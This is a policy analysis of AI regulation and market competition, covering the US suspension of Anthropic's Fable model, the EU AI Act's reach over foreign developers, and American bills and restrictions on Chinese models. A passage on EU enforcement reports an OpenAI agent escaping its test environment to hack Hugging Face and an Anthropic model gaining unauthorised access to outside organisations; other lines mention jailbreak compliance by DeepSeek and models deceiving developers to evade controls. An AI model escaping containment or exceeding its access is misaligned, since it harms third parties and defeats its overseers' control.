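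The deeper problem is that Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model for long programming tasks, in the same week that Fable was unavailable, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8, and a good model at that price would have attracted developers anyway. Moonshot's Kimi K3 offers a rough comparison, because it came out on 16 July, when Fable was back on sale. On a gateway run by the software company Vercel, GLM-5.2 ranked eleventh by volume at the end of June, two weeks after its release. Kimi K3 ranked eighth on the last full day of July, also two weeks after its release, so a Chinese model could evidently grow that fast without an American ban.

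OpenRouter's users are also a poor sample of AI customers, since many choose it to shop around on price. Fable cost $50 per million output tokens, against $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). Price explains the Chinese models' lead on OpenRouter better than the order does. Chinese vendors already had two-thirds of the traffic before the order, and *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) notes that Chinese models took all five top places for the first time in July, when Fable was available again.

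### What businesses paid for

Spending data are better evidence than token counts, because a company can send a huge number of tokens to a cheap model for little money. Vercel's gateway carries tens of trillions of tokens a month from working applications, and Vercel's reports value them at list prices. Ramp, a payments company, records which AI suppliers American businesses pay.

| | May | June | July |
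|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway | 65% | 61% | 65% |
| Open-weight developers' share of that spending | under 4% | under 4% | 8.6% |
| Share of American businesses paying Anthropic (Ramp) | 41.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% |

Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway fell four points to 61% in June and recovered in July. The order may have had little to do with the drop, because the share had also been 61% in April. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reported that open-weight models handled 29% of June's tokens. But the move towards them had begun before the order. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's share of tokens jumped from under 1% in April to 17% in May.

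Chinese open-weight developers' share of spending more than doubled in July. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) attributes more than 90% of that growth to Moonshot and Z.ai. Some companies that paid for GLM-5.2 in July may have first tried it because Fable was unavailable. But Google accounted for most of the share that the large American laboratories lost, and no Google model had been withdrawn.

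According to the same report, Fable's daily volume returned almost exactly to its level before the order, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it in June. Vercel comments that "the customers were different". This is worrying for Anthropic because many early users may have left, but the figure doesn't show how many came back. If 100 teams tried Fable during its few days on sale in June and 1,000 used it in July, nine in ten would be new even if all 100 had returned. Those 100 would have to be using it less, though, for total volume to stay the same.

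Ramp's figures are somewhat reassuring about American businesses. In June, only 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI used the platforms that serve many open-weight and Chinese models, and 93.2% of those also paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. The share using these platforms rose to 6.4% by August. But Ramp's adoption figure includes any business that pays Anthropic, so a company with a monthly subscription would still be counted through an 18-day interruption even if its programmers had switched to another provider.

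Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that Anthropic's growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded. Its annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. The withdrawal therefore hurt Anthropic's overall business only briefly.

### Foreign customers

The order was meant to exclude foreigners, but the spending data contain almost no information about them. Ramp covers American businesses, and Vercel's reports don't separate customers by country. The remaining evidence is mostly statements and one share price.

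Gordon reports that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received access to Mythos before the order. Their governments now knew that Washington could cut off access on a Friday evening. At the G7 summit that month, President Emmanuel Macron of France suggested that Europeans would not buy American models if they feared that the US government might "flip the switch", according to the law firm Cravath (2026). Sung Kim, founder of the South Korean AI company Upstage, called for his country to become as self-reliant as possible. The consultant Paul Triolo expected companies and governments to explore suppliers such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, as well as the better Chinese open-weight models.

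Open weights are attractive here because a hospital in Seoul that has downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep running it whatever the US or Chinese government decides. Z.ai promoted this advantage, posting that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Its shares rose by more than 30% on Monday 15 June, the first trading day after the order. But investors were also reacting to GLM-5.2, and the shares had already risen more than 800% since January, so the jump is weak evidence of how much business investors expected the order to bring Z.ai.

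Distrust of Washington does not necessarily benefit China. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for cyberdefence, which would keep the business with an American company. Sellers have an interest in predicting a rush to self-reliance, and politicians can announce one long before anyone signs a contract. By August, analysts and investors told Hammond that political uncertainty mattered less than price and performance in customers' choice of model, which is some evidence that commercial buyers had become less worried. Governments buy more slowly and plan further ahead, so it would take years of procurement records to know whether they reacted differently.

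The order may have alarmed workers as well. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that it would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Nobody appears to have shown that this happened. If he is right, a rule that treats people differently by nationality could shrink the United States' lead more than one that slows every developer equally.

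### How far the case resembles a mandate

The June order bound only Anthropic, whereas a level-playing-field mandate would have bound OpenAI and Google too. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners late that month at the government's request. Anthropic probably lost more than it would have under a general rule, because its American competitors could take its customers. But the loss to China was probably smaller than if every American company had withdrawn its newest model, since customers who wanted something better than GLM-5.2 could still buy it from an American company.

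The withdrawal was also much more disruptive than most safety duties would be. A company that has built software around a model has to repair that software when the model is withdrawn, whereas a company that has never had the model can wait for it. The Commerce Department gave no notice and published no standard that Anthropic could have met in advance. A department official later told a House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). Much of the foreign alarm was about this arbitrariness and the exclusion of foreigners. A published test that applied to all customers equally would avoid both.

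The order does resemble a delayed model release in one respect, because customers kept the older American models. But it lasted only 18 days, and DeepSeek had put itself three to six months behind the frontier in April, so the delay could not have left Chinese models ahead. Customers mostly stayed with American suppliers, as one would expect when the delay is much shorter than the lead. This does not show that they would have stayed through a six-month licensing review.

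Most customers could also do without Fable. More than two months after its release, it accounted for only about 11% of what Ramp's business customers spent on Anthropic's models, which Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* attributes to its price. Withdrawing a cheaper model that businesses used all day would have tested their loyalty more.

The period after 1 July may be more informative about a safety duty than the ban itself. Fable came back with a stricter classifier that no competitor had to adopt. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks that data retention rules held back sales, though Hammond says the administration imposed them. Anthropic still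 took 65% of spending on Vercel's gateway in July, so a company with a strong product can evidently bear some extra safety burden for a while.

Among American business customers, most of the competitive pressure on Fable at that point came from American companies, which Congress could bind. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost half as much as Fable and brought in more money from Ramp's business customers in July. Anthropic's own Opus 5, released late that month, soon overtook Fable as well. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, Kharazian finds that businesses were moving to cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Chinese and open-weight models were not driving the change.

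## The European Union's AI Act and its reach over foreign developers

The European Union's AI Act sets conditions for everyone who sells AI in the EU's 27 countries, whereas the June order stopped an American company from selling to foreigners. Few frontier developers are European (the French company Mistral is the best known), so the Act's rules for the most capable models fall mainly on American and Chinese companies. This makes the Act the best available test of how far one government can bind developers abroad.

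### Whom the Act covers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act extends the law beyond the EU in two ways. It covers any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that provider is based. A provider is roughly anyone who develops such a system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name, for money or free. The Act also covers foreign companies that supply or use an AI system if people use its output in the EU.

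The output rule is broader, but it applies only to AI systems, meaning finished applications, not the models inside them. Suppose an employer in Lisbon pays a company in Bangalore to rank job applicants with AI. The Act covers the Indian company, even though it has sold no software in Europe, because the employer uses its rankings there. The output rule does not cover the developer whose model powers the ranking tool.

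The Act excludes military and national-security uses. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) reads this second exclusion fairly narrowly, treating an unreleased model as on the market if a company uses it for internal work that is essential to a service it sells to others. But a laboratory that uses its strongest model only for research, and never offers it in Europe, seems to have no obligations under the Act for that model.

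### Duties on models

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models as capable as the most advanced ones, have heavier duties. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is in this category, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less. *Article 55* requires providers to test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find. Providers must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models and their data centres against attack.

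A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training starts. The provider does not need permission to release the model. The costs are therefore mostly fixed costs of testing and paperwork, which are the least likely to make a large developer's customers switch to foreign developers.

A foreign provider of general-purpose AI models must appoint a representative in the EU before it enters the market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can then contact the representative instead of a company abroad. Under *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*, a representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the regulator an early warning, but the representative does not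 pay the developer's fines.

Providers of open-weight models have fewer duties if the models are free and their licence lets anyone use, change and share them. These providers need no representative and can skip the technical documentation, but they must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption ends once a model has systemic risk. By the estimate given earlier, training DeepSeek's V3 took about a third of the 10^25 operations that set the threshold. A model with the same number of active parameters would pass it only after training on about 45 trillion tokens, so an efficient developer can make considerable progress before the heavier duties apply automatically.

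Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €300 million for a developer with €10 billion in revenue and €15 million, or 15% of revenue, for one with €100 million, although the European Commission must keep any fine proportionate. The Commission can also fine a company for sending misleading answers or refusing to give it access to a model.

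### What the Commission can enforce now

The Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit decisions, but not the duties on general-purpose models. Most of the dates below come from 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, and those for models come from the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

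| Rules | When they can be enforced |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models first sold since 2 August 2025 | Since 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models sold before that date | Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| Telling people that they are talking to AI, and labelling deepfakes | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images without consent | Since 2 December 2026 |
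| Stand-alone high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation in member states, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also mentions competitiveness, so fear of falling behind probably contributed.

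The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their Article 55 duties. His firm represents foreign providers in the EU, so he has first-hand knowledge of the process but also a commercial interest in enforcement.

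In September, a spokesman for the European Commission said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The threat would be more credible if the Commission had more staff to enforce it. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each provider that received a letter.

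Two incidents from the summer may show how far the Act applies to laboratory testing. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It remains an open question whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

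The companies can cite the exclusion for testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission can answer that Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, and that its guidelines apply the duties from the start of the main training run. It could also argue that a test that ends in an attack on a live website took place in real-world conditions, whether or not anyone intended that. The answer may depend on whether the escaped model was a version of one already on sale. The Court of Justice would make the final decision, and the guidelines do not bind it.

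### A Chinese developer in three situations

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The table is based on the Commission's guidelines.

| What the developer does | What the developer owes | What the European customer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access to the model in the EU | All the duties on systemic-risk models, including a representative | Only the duties on the product it builds |
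| Publishes the weights, which a German firm downloads and builds into a product | The same, although the download is free | The same, unless it greatly modifies the model |
| Serves only customers outside the EU | Nothing, unless a customer sells a product containing the model in the EU | Nothing |

Selling access is the simplest case. The developer has customers and revenue in Europe, which it would lose if the Commission restricted the model.

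Publishing weights in a repository open to Europeans also counts as putting the model on the market. The provider is the developer, not the website that hosts the file. The German firm would take over as provider only if it changed the model substantially. The Commission's rough test is a third of the original training compute, which here is 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. If the developer ignores its duties, the German firm can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but it might prefer not to draw attention to its own supplier, and it may not know who the supplier is. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that authorities worry about companies unknowingly adopting Chinese models inside other open-source software.

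The developer can try to avoid these obligations with a licence that clearly excludes the EU, as Tencent has done for some of its Hunyuan models. If a firm still builds the model into a product for the European market, the Commission treats that firm as the model's provider, and the firm would have to test for systemic risks and document a training process it had no part in. This resembles the carbon charge's treatment of steel importers, and it gives European firms a strong reason to choose another model. But someone has to detect the use first, which can be hard when a firm runs the model on its own servers.

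The AI Act does not apply to a foreign developer that serves only a bank in Brazil. An American rival that sells the same kind of model in both Brazil and Europe has to test it and report incidents, and it still bears those costs when it bids for the Brazilian contract. The disadvantage is small because testing is mostly a fixed cost. If the EU imposed a six-month wait before release that applied only to European sales, the American company could probably still sell in Brazil during the wait.

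### What European authorities could do about DeepSeek

Fining a company is harder when it has no office or bank account in Europe. The AI Act is too new to have produced such a case, but European data protection authorities have tried to apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to DeepSeek. Like the AI Act, the GDPR covers foreign companies that serve people in Europe.

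In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the two companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected and where they kept it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy.

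Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded that DeepSeek was unlawfully sending Germans' data to China, and in May 2025 asked the company to stop the transfers or withdraw its app. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content. An EU law obliges platforms to examine such reports, but the decision to remove the app lay with the two American companies.

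Neither authority made DeepSeek accept European law, and the pressure worked only through app stores, which left the model's weights available. Microsoft had put DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud service the day before the Italian order, and anyone in Milan could download a copy. Such copies hardly matter for privacy, since a copy on an Italian server sends nothing to China, but they would matter a great deal if the model had a dangerous ability, because a copy is as capable as the original.

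DeepSeek has cooperated with foreign regulators when they asked for changes that were easy to make. South Korea's privacy regulator had downloads of the app suspended in February 2025, and downloads resumed in April after the company changed its privacy practices. In January 2026, Italy's competition authority closed a consumer case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can make things up. Adding a warning takes far less work than a systemic-risk assessment, so these cases are only mild evidence that DeepSeek would carry out such an assessment for the AI Office.

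### Bradford's five conditions

The EU might influence developers it cannot punish if they find it easier to follow one standard everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the Brussels effect in 2012 and named five conditions for it: a large market, the capacity to regulate, strict rules, targets of regulation that cannot move elsewhere, and a product that companies do not want to make in regional versions.

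Siegmann and Anderljung applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), before ChatGPT's release and while the Act was still a proposal. They distinguish a *de facto* effect, in which companies change their products abroad, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the law. They thought both were likely for parts of the EU's rules, and expected the EU to have more influence than the United States or China.

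The EU has about 450 million mostly well-off people, and no large American developer has left its market. A Chinese developer that gives its model weights away, or sells mostly in Asia and Africa, would lose less by staying out.

The Commission has the legal powers, but 36 evaluators are few for the job. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within Europe that the Commission is enforcing the law too slowly and spending too little on it.

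A company adopts the strictest standard worldwide only if meeting it also satisfies every other jurisdiction. The EU requires more safety work than California does, but a model that passes the EU's tests could still fail China's political-content test. The Act also doesn't cap capability or impose a waiting period, so a Brussels effect could not spread either restriction.

The AI Act does well at regulating targets that cannot move. Its duties depend on where a system is sold, so a company cannot avoid them by moving its data centre from Ireland to Texas, and European customers will not move abroad to get a less regulated chatbot.

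AI companies can easily vary only some parts of their products by region. A large training run is far too expensive to repeat for one region, so the model that a company tests for Europe is normally the one it sells everywhere. If the tests lead it to remove a dangerous skill during training, customers in Brazil get the safer model too. But a company can easily add a filter, hold back a feature or block an account in some countries and not in others.

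Companies have repeatedly delayed or withheld AI products in the EU. In 2023, Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about two months later than in most of the world, while Ireland's privacy regulator asked questions. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU at the end of February 2025. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until April 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. Meta denied European companies a licence to its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text.

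These decisions all came before the Commission could enforce the AI Act, and privacy or competition law prompted most of them. They still show that a developer can tolerate leaving Europe out for a while. Most of the products arrived within months, which suggests that developers considered the European market worth the effort of complying.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how providers can meet their duties on transparency, copyright and safety. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign. No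 large Chinese developer was on the list.

The list of signatories shows where the EU's influence is strongest. American companies that disagree about much else signed its safety rules, even though most of their customers live elsewhere. The Chinese companies whose restraint would relieve the pressure on the American ones did not sign. Their absence is a discouraging sign, but it doesn't prove that they will disobey the Act itself, which still binds them if they sell in Europe.

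It is less clear whether the signatories now behave differently worldwide. The safety chapter requires a written framework for managing severe risks, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. Nobody appears to have shown that a company retrained a model, or held one back everywhere, because of the Act. The clearest worldwide effect is on disclosure, since people outside Europe can also read the training data summaries published for European regulators.

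Other governments have borrowed from the Act. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative and sets extra duties based on training compute. This partly supports Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction of a *de jure* effect. Their ranking of Brussels above Washington looks weaker, because a letter from the Commerce Department cut off every customer in Europe from Fable within hours, while the AI Act has not yet changed what Americans can buy.

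### Do the rules help China?

*Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argues that European rules work against American companies, which spend money and engineers' time on compliance while Chinese rivals, who face no comparable burden at home, expand abroad. ITIF is a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology and takes money from large technology companies.

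Most of ITIF's evidence comes from laws other than the AI Act. ITIF says that Meta devoted 590,000 engineering hours, a year's work for 355 full-time engineers, to complying with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and that uncertainty about the law led Microsoft to delay its AI assistant in Europe. Five American companies are gatekeepers under the DMA, which covers only one Chinese service. ITIF calculates that American companies have paid 83% of all GDPR fines but supply only 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications services.

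The DMA does apply mainly to American companies, because it covers the largest platforms, most of which are American. But 355 engineers are less than half a percent of the 80,000 employees in Krishnan's Facebook example. Comparing fines with imports is also misleading, because American technology companies sell to Europeans largely through subsidiaries in Ireland, and those sales are not imports from the United States in the ordinary sense. Chinese-owned companies face fines too. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly for sending Europeans' data to China.

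The AI Act's duties on models apply at the same threshold to OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, not to a list of designated gatekeepers. An American company that complies therefore does not lose a European sale to a Chinese one that lawfully skips the tests. Breaches of these duties carry fines of up to 3% of global revenue. The 7% maximum that ITIF warns about is for prohibited uses of AI.

ITIF's figures on China's growth also fit its argument poorly. It cites a RAND study in which Chinese language models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1. The largest gains were in developing countries, where European law does not apply. The release of a cheap and capable new model explains that jump better than the work American engineers do to comply with European rules.

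ITIF could have made a stronger argument about enforcement. American companies have offices, revenue and reputations in Europe, so they answer the AI Office's letters and would have to pay its fines. A Chinese developer whose weights are already on European servers could ignore both. If the Commission pursued only the companies it could easily reach, the same law would cost American developers more than Chinese ones. The Commission could reduce that gap by holding European cloud companies and resellers responsible for the foreign models they offer, but this would probably require amending the Act, which places the duties for models mainly on their developers.

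## American release reviews, pending bills and limits on Chinese models

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act. The White House asks leading American developers to show the government their strongest models before release, and Congress is considering bills that would require these reviews. Other measures keep some Chinese models out of government offices. Very little of this yet applies to the Chinese models that an American company's customers might buy instead.

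### A voluntary review before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after calling off a signing in May. The order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets up a review for models unusually good at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

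A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can help officials choose which of them get early access. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that its section on this process does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

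The 30-day review need not delay a release, since a developer can run its own final tests at the same time. Even if every American model came out a month later, the average lead over China would shrink from seven months to six and stay there.

The agencies had 60 days to work out the details, and the White House has kept the resulting framework private. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said the framework would focus on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and exempt open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by American companies.

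If those reports are right, the exemption is odd. Open models were less capable than the best closed ones in August, so most would have fallen below the NSA's threshold anyway. The exemption matters only for an open model good enough at hacking to cross the threshold, and a review before release would be most useful for such a model because its developer cannot recall the weights afterwards. On the other hand, reviewing only American open models would leave developers who want free weights with Chinese models, which already lead that part of the market.

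Some observers doubt that the review is really voluntary. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that in mid-October its coverage of models was still unclear. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic showed what officials could do to a company that displeased them, a risk that an American developer now has to consider before declining a review.

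A Chinese developer risks much less by declining a pre-release review, and is unlikely to want to give the NSA an unreleased model. The American government can still test a Chinese open-weight model after its release without permission. In 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Potential customers could treat this finding as a warning, but it did not require DeepSeek to change the model or American companies to stop offering it.

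### The White House accord and its auditors

A second voluntary arrangement followed on 29 September, when Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord left open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

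The Super Intelligence (SI) Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now oversees the accord. Its name reflects Trump's instruction that agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

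The accord had no deadlines until early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates the six companies have now accepted. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

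The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Federal Trade Commission can still treat a company's broken promise to consumers as a deceptive practice, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's vice chairs. But a company can hire an auditor and convene a committee without changing or delaying any model.

For the same reason, these pledges put the signatories at little disadvantage against Chinese competitors. The accord does more to even out competition among the six, since each has promised the same things by the same dates. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both offer Chinese open-weight models through their cloud services. An accord that included the cloud companies as hosts could have covered some Chinese models without a signature from the Chinese government or a Hangzhou developer.

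### Three bills with power to block a release

Three serious AI proposals are pending in Congress. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The oldest bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Its provisions on frontier models came from a 269-page discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The July version covered developers that spend substantially on AI research and development, according to a press release from Obernolte's office. Developers' duties depended on their size and included independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin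 offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Large developers would also have to join a public registry and disclose who ultimately owns them.

The July bill's list of critical safety incidents includes theft of model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A new under secretary of commerce would receive the incident reports and license the independent organisations that check developers.

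The July bill was meant to replace differing state rules with one national standard. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revision is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. He had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in September, and argued that the law should require them everywhere, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). Hashim and colleagues think his bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

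The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, first published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve, or how much computing power and other inputs go into them.

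| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the company |
| How the government can stop a release | It can block a dangerous model | It can refuse approval | It can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Limits on the pace of progress | No | No | Yes |

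SAFE would put American developers under the most pressure from abroad, because it is the only one of the three that could hold back development as well as release. If CAISI held American developers to half the pace of their foreign competitors, a seven-month lead would disappear in 14 months. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Chinese laboratories would face no comparable check, because China's rules exempt models used only internally.

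### How the bills would work on a Chinese model

Congress can regulate a Chinese company's sales to Americans. The July House draft of FRONTIER provides for oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", but that phrase would probably not extend the bill to a model that a Chinese company trains in Hangzhou and sells in Brazil. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce does not make a statute apply abroad. To cover such a model, Congress would have to state more explicitly that the bill applies outside the United States.

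Measuring a developer by its spending, as the July version did, could also favour Chinese companies. Engineers cost less in China, and DeepSeek has shown how much an efficient company can do with a small training budget. A Chinese developer could match an American model while spending too little to be covered. US regulators would struggle to check the accounts of a private Chinese company. Alibaba, which is listed in New York and publishes its research spending, would be easier to assess than DeepSeek.

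The MONITOR Act's licence would be the simplest to turn into a condition for access to the American market. If it applied to any advanced model offered to Americans, Alibaba would need approval before selling them Qwen4-Max. The independent evaluators would need Alibaba's cooperation because the company has not released the model's weights. Alibaba could refuse and give up its American sales, much as a steel exporter can avoid Europe's carbon charge by selling elsewhere.

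The licence would work differently for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public since 4 November. Evaluators could download the model and test it without Moonshot's help, so the company could not block a review by refusing to answer letters. If the model failed, the government could order American websites and cloud companies to stop offering it, but copies already downloaded would remain.

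SAFE's main safeguard would be hard to apply abroad. Neither Moonshot nor Beijing is likely to let American officials work inside a Chinese laboratory, and CAISI could not check a limit on the pace of development without officials there. The draft's liability rules would have some effect on Chinese companies with American assets but very little on others. Congress could instead require foreign developers to provide equivalent evidence of safety, and bar their models if they did not. Without such a requirement, SAFE, the strictest of the three bills, would also be the most uneven in its effect on American and Chinese companies.

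### Keeping Chinese models out

The bills would make Chinese developers meet a standard. Other measures exclude their models because they are Chinese, and these have advanced furthest in restricting government use. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025. In the defence act that Trump signed that December, Congress told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems and generally barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

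The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, proposed a broader rule for federal purchasing. A government council would list AI from foreign adversaries, including China, and agencies could not buy or use listed AI without an exemption, such as one for research. Rules like these protect government data and contracts, but they don't restrict a hospital in Ohio that subscribes to a Chinese model, unless its work falls under a federal contract.

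A 2019 executive order gives the Commerce Department a much broader power. The department can prohibit Americans from buying, installing or using information technology from a foreign adversary if it finds an unacceptable risk to national security. In 2024, it used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. In January 2025, it banned certain Chinese and Russian software in connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year.

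DeepSeek's app would be a fairly easy target for the same power, because it sends Americans' conversations to servers in China. An order could also bar American businesses from buying access to models that run on those servers. Some customers would get around the order through foreign resellers, but large companies generally wouldn't risk a penalty to save money on AI.

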